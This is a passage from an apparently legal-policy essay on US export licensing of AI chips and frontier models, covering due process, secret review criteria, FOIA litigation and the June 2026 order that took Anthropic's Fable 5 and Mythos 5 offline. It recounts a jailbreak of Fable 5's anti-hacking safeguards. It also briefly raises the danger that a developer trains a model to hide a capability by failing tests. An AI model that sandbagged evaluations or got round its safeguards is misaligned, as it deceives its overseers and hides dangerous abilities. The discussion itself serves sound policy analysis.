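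BIS could publish its standards without revealing how it catches people who break them, just as tax authorities publish their rates but not how they choose whom to audit. It could tell buyers that it wants to know their owners, their customers and the location of every chip, while keeping secret which shipping records it compares and who its informants are.

Secrecy can also keep information from the people best placed to spot a front company. On December 1 Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not properly enforce the new rules because it lacked records of who was buying the chips, and that it had asked Washington for a list, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The confidentiality rules for license records and export filings may allow Washington to share names privately with a friendly government. BIS has threatened countries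 that "tolerate evasion" of the rule with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia could face those penalties for failing to stop importers it cannot identify.

### Owing an explanation

The burden on buyers can be heavy. An operator that has borrowed to build a data center must still repay the loan if it cannot get the chips to fill it. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

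American law offers two arguments against the claim that such an operator deserves an explanation. First, nobody has a right to export. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court held that no individual has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. A license to sell abroad seems more like a privilege than property. Second, the Constitution generally does not protect foreign companies abroad, as the Court stated in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), although a foreign company with property in the United States may have a better claim.

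These answers largely settle what a Singapore buyer could win in an American court today, but not what Congress or BIS ought to provide. BIS already gives applicants some reasons and a chance to respond before a denial becomes final, even though nobody has a right to make these exports. But the applicant is usually the American exporter, so the buyer, who may know far more about its own shareholders, hears only what the exporter passes on.

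Neither answer fits the Ohio cloud company well. It is an American company that wants to use chips at home, so the lack of a right to export is irrelevant. It might still lose in court, because judges normally require a "legitimate claim of entitlement" before they order a fair procedure, and an applicant has no such claim to a license that officials may refuse at will. If Congress wrote criteria that obliged officials to approve anyone who met them, applicants would have a much stronger claim. Published criteria could therefore give applicants procedural rights, which is one reason an agency might prefer to keep its criteria loose.

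### Three buyers under *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Once someone has a claim to fair procedure, American courts decide how much procedure is enough by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits. Officials decided from medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire that his disability had ended, let him reply in writing, and stopped the payments before he could have a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

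- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the Court thought that doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence, that an in-person hearing would add little, and that he could collect back payments if he won later.

Suppose a Chinese military supplier, a Singapore data center and an Ohio cloud company each want 2,000 H200s, and a safety regime requires a license for all three. The test is a sensible way to work out what each is owed, although it would not strictly apply to the first two, which are foreign companies abroad.

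The two commercial buyers have much the same private interest in their business. They are worse placed than Eldridge in one respect, because winning an appeal cannot give them back a lost year. By the time a data center wins, its customers may have gone elsewhere and the chips will be a generation old. That favors giving buyers a chance to answer before a refusal becomes final. The military supplier loses money too, but the United States has little reason to give weight to the supplier's interest in arming a rival.

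Officials are least likely to make a mistake about the military supplier, provided that it really is one. If it openly sells radar to the Chinese army, a hearing will not change the decision. But officials do sometimes get the label wrong. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company because the Pentagon's evidence was too weak. A company labeled a supplier therefore needs a way to show that the label is wrong, but not much more.

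In the Singapore data center case, officials have to infer who is behind the company from shareholdings, travel and shipping data. All of these can mislead, as the gap between Nvidia's sales and the chips in use showed. Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed ended with a warning to a former executive for giving the police inaccurate information. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the company was a front that two governments failed to detect for some time, or whether the suspicions went further than the evidence. The buyer has the share register, customer contracts and server logs, so officials could prevent many mistakes by telling it the substance of their concern.

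In Ohio, the dispute would more likely concern locks, passwords and what the company plans to train. Officials could send an inspector, and the company could correct a misunderstanding or fix the fault within weeks. An explanation here helps prevent harm as well as error, because a company won't fix security weaknesses it doesn't know about.

The government's interest in secrecy is strongest in the military supplier's case and weakest in the Ohio case. An explanation to the military supplier may expose an informant and gains the government nothing, because no change the supplier could make would earn it a license. An explanation to the Singapore buyer carries some of the same danger if the buyer is a front. If the buyer is honest, the explanation gains a customer for American technology, which BIS says it wants the world to adopt for legitimate purposes. The Ohio case will seldom involve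 an informant. The main burden there is staff time, which could be large for an agency whose licensing staff has barely grown since 2013. A size threshold would keep most domestic orders out of the system.

On this weighing, the three buyers should get something like this:

| | Reasons for a refusal | Chance to answer | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military supplier | The legal ground only | Evidence of mistaken identity | Of its identity only |
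| Singapore data center | The substance of the concern, without the source | In writing before the refusal is final, with an offer of inspection | Yes, by someone who can see the secret evidence |
| Ohio cloud company | Full reasons, given privately if they describe a security weakness | In writing before the refusal is final, with time to fix the fault | Yes, by a court |

All three could read the criteria in advance, even if the supplier's were just one line stating that BIS refuses such buyers. In an emergency, officials could also act first and explain afterwards. If they had good grounds to think that the Singapore company would ship its chips to China within days, they could stop the sale at once, much as health inspectors may destroy spoiled food before they hear from its owner.

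### The buyer's passport

An AI model that could help someone make a pathogen is no safer in Ohio than in Shanghai, so it is unclear why a company in Ohio should get a better hearing than one in Shanghai.

Part of the reply is that the regime can apply the same safety standard to every buyer but vary the procedure. The Ohio company gets fuller reasons because giving them would expose fewer secrets and do more good, but it may still get the same refusal.

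The objection applies more strongly to the November rule, because the rule excludes companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) notes that Singapore's ministries drew attention to this exclusion in their first statement. The exclusion is defensible as a measure against smuggling, since BIS can more easily investigate and fine an American parent. But it would make little sense as a safety measure, because a thief could steal a badly guarded model from an American-owned building in Malaysia as easily as from a Malaysian-owned one.

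It also exposes a weakness in the fourth step. The Chinese supplier bears a burden too, so the third step alone cannot justify treating it worse. The difference depends on whether the government wants the buyer's cooperation, whether an explanation would expose a source, and whether the buyer could say anything useful in reply. Nationality is a rough and sometimes misleading guide to those facts. A better version of the fourth step would have officials explain every refusal by default and withhold only what they can tie to a particular source, investigation or exploitable weakness. A children's hospital in Shanghai might then get a fuller answer than an Ohio company that smugglers had set up.

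## Publishing the criteria for a decision

An explanation given with the refusal of an export license comes too late for a buyer who has already leased a building for the goods. Buyers can read published criteria before they commit money, but the criteria help only if they are specific enough for buyers to predict the decision.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Export licensing uses both. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, had an exception for small orders. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), it let exporters send any one buyer up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year, or about 1,700 H200s. A university in Thailand that wanted 1,000 of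 them could have worked out that its order probably qualified. If the test had been whether the sale was "consistent with national security", the university could not have worked this out from the wording, even though that test would also count as a published criterion.

Rules are better than standards only for some decisions. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write, because officials must settle the details in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because everyone has to work out the details again in each case. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when similar cases keep coming up, as they do with chip orders. They suit frontier models less well, since only a few appear each year and the next one may be dangerous in a way that nobody listed. Officials can also publish something in between, such as a standard with examples, or a presumption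 of denial, which makes the likely answer clear without guaranteeing it.

### Fuller's argument

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic argument for publishing rules in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king named Rex who sets out to reform the law and fails in eight ways. In one of them, Rex writes a code, keeps it secret, and decides his subjects' disputes by it. They resent this because they cannot follow rules they have never seen. Fuller saw law as the enterprise of governing conduct by rules, and a secret rule can be used to judge people's conduct afterwards but not to guide it.

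Fuller argued that publishing regulations matters even though hardly anyone reads them, because the few who do set patterns that the rest follow. The lawyers for a Toronto hospital's cloud provider will study the Federal Register even though the hospital won't. Publication also lets outsiders criticize a rule and check whether officials follow it. Rex also fails by publishing good rules and then ignoring them when he decides cases.

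Fuller did not think this model suited every government task. He doubted that officials could allocate scarce things such as airline routes and broadcasting licenses under fixed general rules, because each award depends on all the others and on changing conditions. Licensing H200 sales to China is somewhat similar, since officials are rationing a limited supply while bargaining with Beijing. Deciding whether a data center in Ohio is secure enough is more like inspecting a building for fire safety. One company can pass without reducing another's chance of passing, so Fuller's exception gives a safety regulator little excuse for keeping its criteria unpublished.

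### What BIS managed to publish

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, sorted countries into three tiers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that 18 allies, including Canada and the United Kingdom, faced almost no restriction on buying advanced chips. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not buy them at all. Most other countries could buy them up to a cap. Companies could exceed the cap by meeting security standards and reporting rules, and a government could raise its country's cap by reaching an understanding with Washington. BIS would presume approval for license applications below the cap, according to Kelley Drye.

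The rule was also the first to control model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Nobody could export those weights to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere outside the United States, only companies with headquarters in top-tier countries could store them, and only in data centers that met standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff vetting and independence of supply.

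A company could answer most of these questions from its own records. It knew where its headquarters was and how much computing had gone into its model. A top-tier company with permission to build beyond the caps also knew whether it was keeping 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries, as the rule required. But a company could not see how much of a country's cap other buyers had already used, because individual licenses are confidential. Applicants could have applied the cap to themselves only if BIS had published a running total.

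The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also explained its reasoning in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which cites intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave companies about four months to study the rule before they had to comply with most of it, and linked that delay to ECRA's requirement that rules be transparent and predictable.

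Opponents used the text to argue against the rule. In April 2025, seven Republican senators urged Commerce to withdraw it, arguing that it would drive countries toward cheap Chinese substitutes. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS now called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", which is a fair concern about detailed criteria in general. The text ran to 41 pages of the Federal Register, and a small buyer might have preferred a shorter, less detailed rule.

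The official text then stopped matching what officials did, so anyone who relied on it would have prepared for requirements that nobody was enforcing. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS removed most of it on November 19, 2026. During that time, Morrison Foerster notes, it was unclear which parts still applied, because some of them restated older guidance. BIS had issued the instruction not to enforce the rule in a press release and had not sent it to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO concluded that this instruction was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress.

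The January 2026 rule on chips for China is just as precise about the product but much vaguer about the licensing decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's processing score is about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the limit. The rule names both chips as examples but gives no reason for the 21,000 figure, so the Bureau may have based it on existing products rather than on an estimate of danger.

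An exporter can use its own records to check some of the conditions. For the 50 percent cap, it adds up the processing power of the chips of that model it has shipped to American customers since sales began. Its exports to China and Macau can total up to half of that. If it has shipped a million chips to American customers, it can export up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

Other conditions require a judgment or a forecast. The exporter must certify that the Chinese order will not take factory capacity that would otherwise have been used to make similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia doesn't own those factories, and nobody can observe what they would otherwise have made. The customer must have "rigorous" screening procedures, but the rule doesn't define "rigorous". The testing laboratory must meet clear criteria for independence, such as having no financial stake in the parties,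 but BIS may revoke its qualification "at any time and for any reason", and may announce the revocation in a letter to an exporter.

The rule calls the case-by-case review itself "discretionary" and lists no factors for it. The approvals that followed reportedly limited each buyer to 75,000 Nvidia chips, a cap that appears nowhere in the rule. The rule also doesn't mention the 25 percent share of sales that President Trump had announced in December. Nvidia could therefore learn from the rule how to get its application considered, but not how many chips Tencent could buy.

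Export-control law did not require BIS to leave those things out, because ECRA's confidentiality clause does not cover the standards that officials write. ECRA lists "apprising the public of changes in policy, regulations, and procedures" among the government's powers. It exempts BIS from consulting the public before making a rule, but not from the duty under FOIA to publish its rules in the Federal Register.

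### The unpublished framework for frontier models

The government has been far less open about AI models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cybersecurity and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models meet that threshold.

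The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to:

- ask whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

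The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, traces that disclaimer to a dispute over an earlier draft, which would have allowed 90 days of access. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice.

On June 26, before the framework existed, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the company wrote that it had done so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

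The delay lasted less than two weeks and may have had a good reason. But officials limited the release about five weeks before they finished writing the terms for such reviews. OpenAI also could not have learned from the order how long to expect the delay to last, because the order's 30 days cover the period before trusted partners get a model, and it sets no deadline for moving from those partners to the public. The next developer could not look up what OpenAI had to show to get approval.

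Officials finished the framework around August 1 but did not publish it. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House previewed it for selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for its release, arguing that secrecy favors the biggest laboratories. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it as of September 10.

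Officials may have left out open-source companies for the innocent reason that the framework does not apply to them. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code, but open-source companies can't confirm that they are exempt without reading it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what else remained unclear in October, including which models are covered and whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A Canadian or British safety agency that tests American models would need to know whether such sharing is allowed.

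### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The nonprofit group Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on August 7. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Two weeks later the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms given to companies that join a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

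On October 30 the government refused to release any records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and claimed they could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

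| Records withheld | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 4 confidential business information, and Exemption 5 privileged communications within the government. Exemption 3 requires a statute that protects the information, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It did not rely on ECRA's confidentiality clause, although BIS is one of the agencies the response covers. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6.

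Exemption 4 is plausible for the 28 messages, because the government says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists. Exemption 5 looks weaker for the framework. It protects the advice that leads up to a decision, and in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to policies an agency has adopted and applies. The government also invokes a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that privilege for an unclassified directive on global development that the White House had circulated widely among agencies, and compared the government's position to governing by "secret law". The White House has shown this framework to people outside the government.

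Exemption 1 is the government's best argument, since judges usually defer to officials about what would endanger national security. But an agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The seven pages about a voluntary program probably contain at least one sentence that can be released, given that the order already reveals who decides and how long the government may have access.

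FOIA also restricts secret criteria directly. Agencies must publish their general policies in the Federal Register, and they cannot use an unpublished one against a person who had no actual notice of it. This would do little for OpenAI, which has presumably had notice. It could help a small developer whom nobody briefed, but only if the policy is of a kind that agencies must publish. The exemption for classified information also applies to this requirement.

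### Whether a voluntary program needs public criteria

The program's voluntary status would justify keeping its criteria unpublished only if developers could decline without fear of consequences. OpenAI accepted the limited release two weeks after the government used export controls against Anthropic, and that action probably influenced its decision. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, treats the sequence as an implicit threat to every developer. The timing fits that reading but does not prove it, and OpenAI had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, a large customer.

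Tillipman focuses on those other reasons. Agencies could favor suppliers that take part, and a contractor selling to the government could require the laboratory whose model it uses to take part too. FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, is a precedent. It began as guidance to agencies and became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and Congress later wrote it into statute. But companies could at least read FedRAMP's standards throughout.

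Nothing in the order stops the NSA director from designating a model whose developer never asked to take part. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer might therefore lose business over a designation without knowing the reason for it.

### The argument from evasion

The best argument for keeping criteria secret is that people who know exactly where the line is can stop just short of it. This happened after BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. Its main rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of two published limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of the link to other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the processing power of a restricted chip but a slower link. Nvidia later did the same with the H800, which was also legal.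 BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought many of these chips. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

Secrecy would not have prevented this. Nvidia had to know which of its chips needed a license, so BIS would have had to tell it the limit or answer questions about each new design. A company with many products could work out a hidden limit from the answers. Hiding the limit would mainly have kept it from smaller companies and from outside experts who might have warned that link speed was a poor test. BIS had picked a limit that Nvidia could satisfy without making the chip much less useful, and it fixed the problem by choosing a better one.

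Splitting orders to stay under a threshold is another form of evasion. A smuggler who knew about the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders could have set up ten companies and ordered 1,700 H200s through each. American banking law faces the same problem because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress kept that figure public and made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. The November 2026 rule on remote access similarly adds together data centers that operate as a linked whole. On the day it took effect, Morrison Foerster was advising operators to assess whether officials would count their sites together and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese companies. Some clients will use that advice to comply and others to stay under the threshold, and BIS will have to tell them apart by inspecting how the sites work.

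With AI models, evasion depends on what officials measure. If the published threshold is an amount of training computation, a developer can find a more efficient way to produce an equally dangerous model below it. Officials would then need to revise the threshold or keep a power to regulate dangerous models below it. If the threshold is an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, a developer who stops short of it has done what the regulator wanted. The remaining danger is that a developer trains a model to hide the ability by failing the test.

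That danger is a good reason to hide the test questions. Tillipman accepts that developers would game a benchmark almost immediately if they could see its prompts, attack methods and detailed scoring, but rejects secrecy about the standard, the designation or the way to challenge it. The January chip rule similarly publishes the certifications that exporters must make, but leaves BIS to check them by "any methods it deems appropriate".

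The other worry is that publication would reveal dangerous capabilities. A test that contains a working attack on a hospital's software would help criminals even if no developer cheated on it. So would a report of the flaws a model found, at least until someone fixes them. Scores are harder to judge. An exact threshold might show which defenses the NSA expects to fail, which is a plausible reason to classify the numbers. But it would not justify hiding a general description of the abilities that matter, especially since developers advertise them. Anthropic announced its Mythos model's hacking abilities in April, before the government had a framework.

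### What the framework could make public

Much of the framework's likely content has nothing to do with test questions or software flaws. Some of it already appears in the published order, without apparent harm.

| Part of the review | What the order makes public | What officials could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA director, after consulting named officials | Who can reconsider a decision |
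| Which models are covered | Those with advanced cyber capabilities above an unstated threshold | A general description of those abilities, and whether open models count |
| Deadlines | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | A time limit for the designation and for general release |
| Consequences | Early access for partners chosen with the government's help | Any effect on contracts, exports or public release |
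| Trusted partners | That their early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure | How officials choose them, and perhaps their names later |
| Test questions, attack methods and detailed scoring | That a classified process exists | Little beyond the general method |
| Software flaws found in testing | Nothing about particular flaws | Details after a fix is in place |

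The choice of partners for early access deserves more openness than it has had. Early access to a model that finds security holes is valuable, and the Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving it to one political party's national committee and not the other's, though the Center offers no evidence that this has happened. Published selection criteria would make such favoritism easier to challenge and would also protect honest officials from being accused of it. The case for publishing partners' names is less clear, because thieves could use a list of companies holding an unreleased model to choose targets. That risk shrinks once the model is on general sale.

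The government has some experience running confidential tests more openly. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under publicly announced agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had reported more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Tillipman recounts that in June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing about its assessments while they put the order into effect. Tillipman proposes that the center publish a common method and accredit outside testers, with the NSA supplying the secret details of threats in an annex. The center lacks the money and legal authority to do this, and its reports could not block a release. Officials might find it harder to be open once a published finding can delay a company's launch.

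## License requirements imposed by private letter

BIS can also require a license without publishing anything. It sends one company what exporters call an is-informed letter, and that company then needs a license for the transactions the letter describes. For years officials used these letters mainly to stop particular sales to China and other rivals. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one to cut foreigners off from two AI models, and Americans lost access as well.

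### How an is-informed letter works

Part 744 of the EAR controls exports based on who will use an item and for what purpose. Many of its rules depend on what the exporter knows. For example, under § 744.22, a company needs a license to export almost anything, even an ordinary laptop, if it knows the item is for the military intelligence services of any of ten countries, including China and Russia.

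Officials often know or suspect that an export is meant for military-intelligence use when the exporter doesn't. Paragraph (b) of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* therefore lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of "an unacceptable risk" of such use. BIS lists nine sections of Part 744 with a clause like this, covering dangers from nuclear weapons to military buyers of microprocessors. Congress endorsed the practice in ECRA, which directs Commerce to maintain a process for informing people individually that they need a license.

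Under several of the older clauses, such as the one on nuclear uses, notice must come from a deputy assistant secretary or at that official's direction. It can be oral if a signed letter follows within two working days. The military-intelligence rule doesn't specify who must sign. The Defense, Energy and State departments also don't have to agree to a letter, as they normally would to a license application. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process, according to S&P Global (2026).

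The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) states that each letter specifies which items or activities need a license, how BIS will review applications, and how to apply. It doesn't list the facts behind the decision among the letter's contents. The requirement takes effect at once, so the company must halt even a shipment already on its way. Ignoring the letter carries the same civil and criminal penalties as breaking a published rule.

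The letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor with an identical product can keep selling to the same buyer and may never learn of the letter. BIS does not publish the letters, and ECRA's confidentiality clause probably lets it refuse requests for them. The recipient seems free to disclose its letter, and publicly traded companies may have to tell their investors, which is how many of the known letters became public.

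BIS has also kept some of its other warnings private. In 2024 it sent selected companies letters naming nearly 700 foreign suppliers that it linked to the diversion of goods to Russia. A spokesperson would not say why BIS had not published the list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024). An exporter that got no letter could have sold to one of those suppliers in good faith.

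### Chips, chipmaking tools and the case for letters

On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip above a set level of performance. Five days later, Nvidia told investors that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk. Earlier that year, BIS had written to KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, three American makers of chipmaking tools, about sales to advanced Chinese factories. In October, it published restrictions on both chips and tools that applied to everyone. According to Just Security, such letters often precede public restrictions.

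Some letters never become rules. In April 2025 Nvidia learned that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the published limits, and it took a charge of about $4.5 billion. The next month BIS wrote to the main suppliers of chip-design software, requiring licenses for their sales to China. It withdrew those requirements in early July, as the United States and China carried out a trade deal. The published regulations showed neither the requirements nor their withdrawal.

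The usual argument for letters is that they are faster than rules. A letter saves the weeks it takes to draft a general rule and clear it with other agencies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that letters also avoid the delay of public notice and comment, but this advantage is smaller than it sounds because ECRA already excuses BIS from consulting the public before it makes a rule.

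Letters can also be more precise, because BIS can stop one product from reaching one suspicious buyer without burdening every hospital that orders the same chip. A front company learns from a public listing that it needs a new name, whereas a supplier who has received a letter can quietly let the order lapse. But the front company can then turn to a supplier who received no letter, so private notice works best when there are few suppliers and BIS can write to all of them.

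### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in software.

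Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy said the concern extended to the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models.

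On June 12 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter's main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick explained how to apply and warned of civil and criminal penalties.

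"Foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered a Canadian student in Ohio and some of Anthropic's own engineers. It did not cover Americans using the models in the United States, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality and chose to shut the models off for everyone rather than risk a violation.

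According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited § 744.22, the military-intelligence rule, and a section of ECRA on emerging technology, which allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". But under the US Code, those controls are for technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. In 2018, BIS asked for comments on candidate technologies that included artificial intelligence in general. It is hard to read that request as identifying two models released eight years later.

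The letter did not describe the danger, name a military intelligence service that might use the models, or explain why the requirement had to be worldwide. The published policy under § 744.22 is a presumption of denial. Under a literal reading of that policy, an application to serve a hospital in Toronto would have started from the same presumption as one to serve Russian military intelligence.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. A company that had received an ordinary notice of intent to deny would already have some of those answers.

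### The disputed facts

The government first gave its side through David Sacks, an adviser to the president and formerly the White House's lead on AI. In a post on X reported by Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the jailbreak as giving users a working cyber weapon.

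Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, describes a much smaller problem. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It described the flaws as minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before indicated that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat.

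The two sides' seemingly conflicting accounts of the 90 minutes could both be honest if officials demanded a fix and Anthropic replied that the problem was too small to justify one.

Most of the public evidence about how serious the jailbreak was favors Anthropic. The company later tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw a copy of the findings, said the prompts were designed for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its tests, but Moussouris's account also supports its position.

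The jailbreak may not have been the whole reason, though, because it doesn't easily explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was available only to trusted partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic reportedly ended the company's access when asked.

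*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another report, from a single source, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. If this was the government's real concern, tests showing that the jailbreak was trivial would not have addressed it.

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is also part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding would be an unusual reason for an emergency order, unless the concern was who had access.

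Some observers suspected that a grudge motivated the June order. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This evidence is circumstantial, but the government could have weakened the suspicion by publishing its reasons, and it chose not to.

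### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. Lutnick wrote again on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic itself. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Reddie (2026) describes the organizations as major US firms and government agencies. Neither account includes the criteria for being listed.

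Commerce lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, dates the return of public access to June 30, but Anthropic wrote in its post that users would have to wait until July 1. The license requirement therefore lasted 18 days, and the public shutdown lasted slightly longer.

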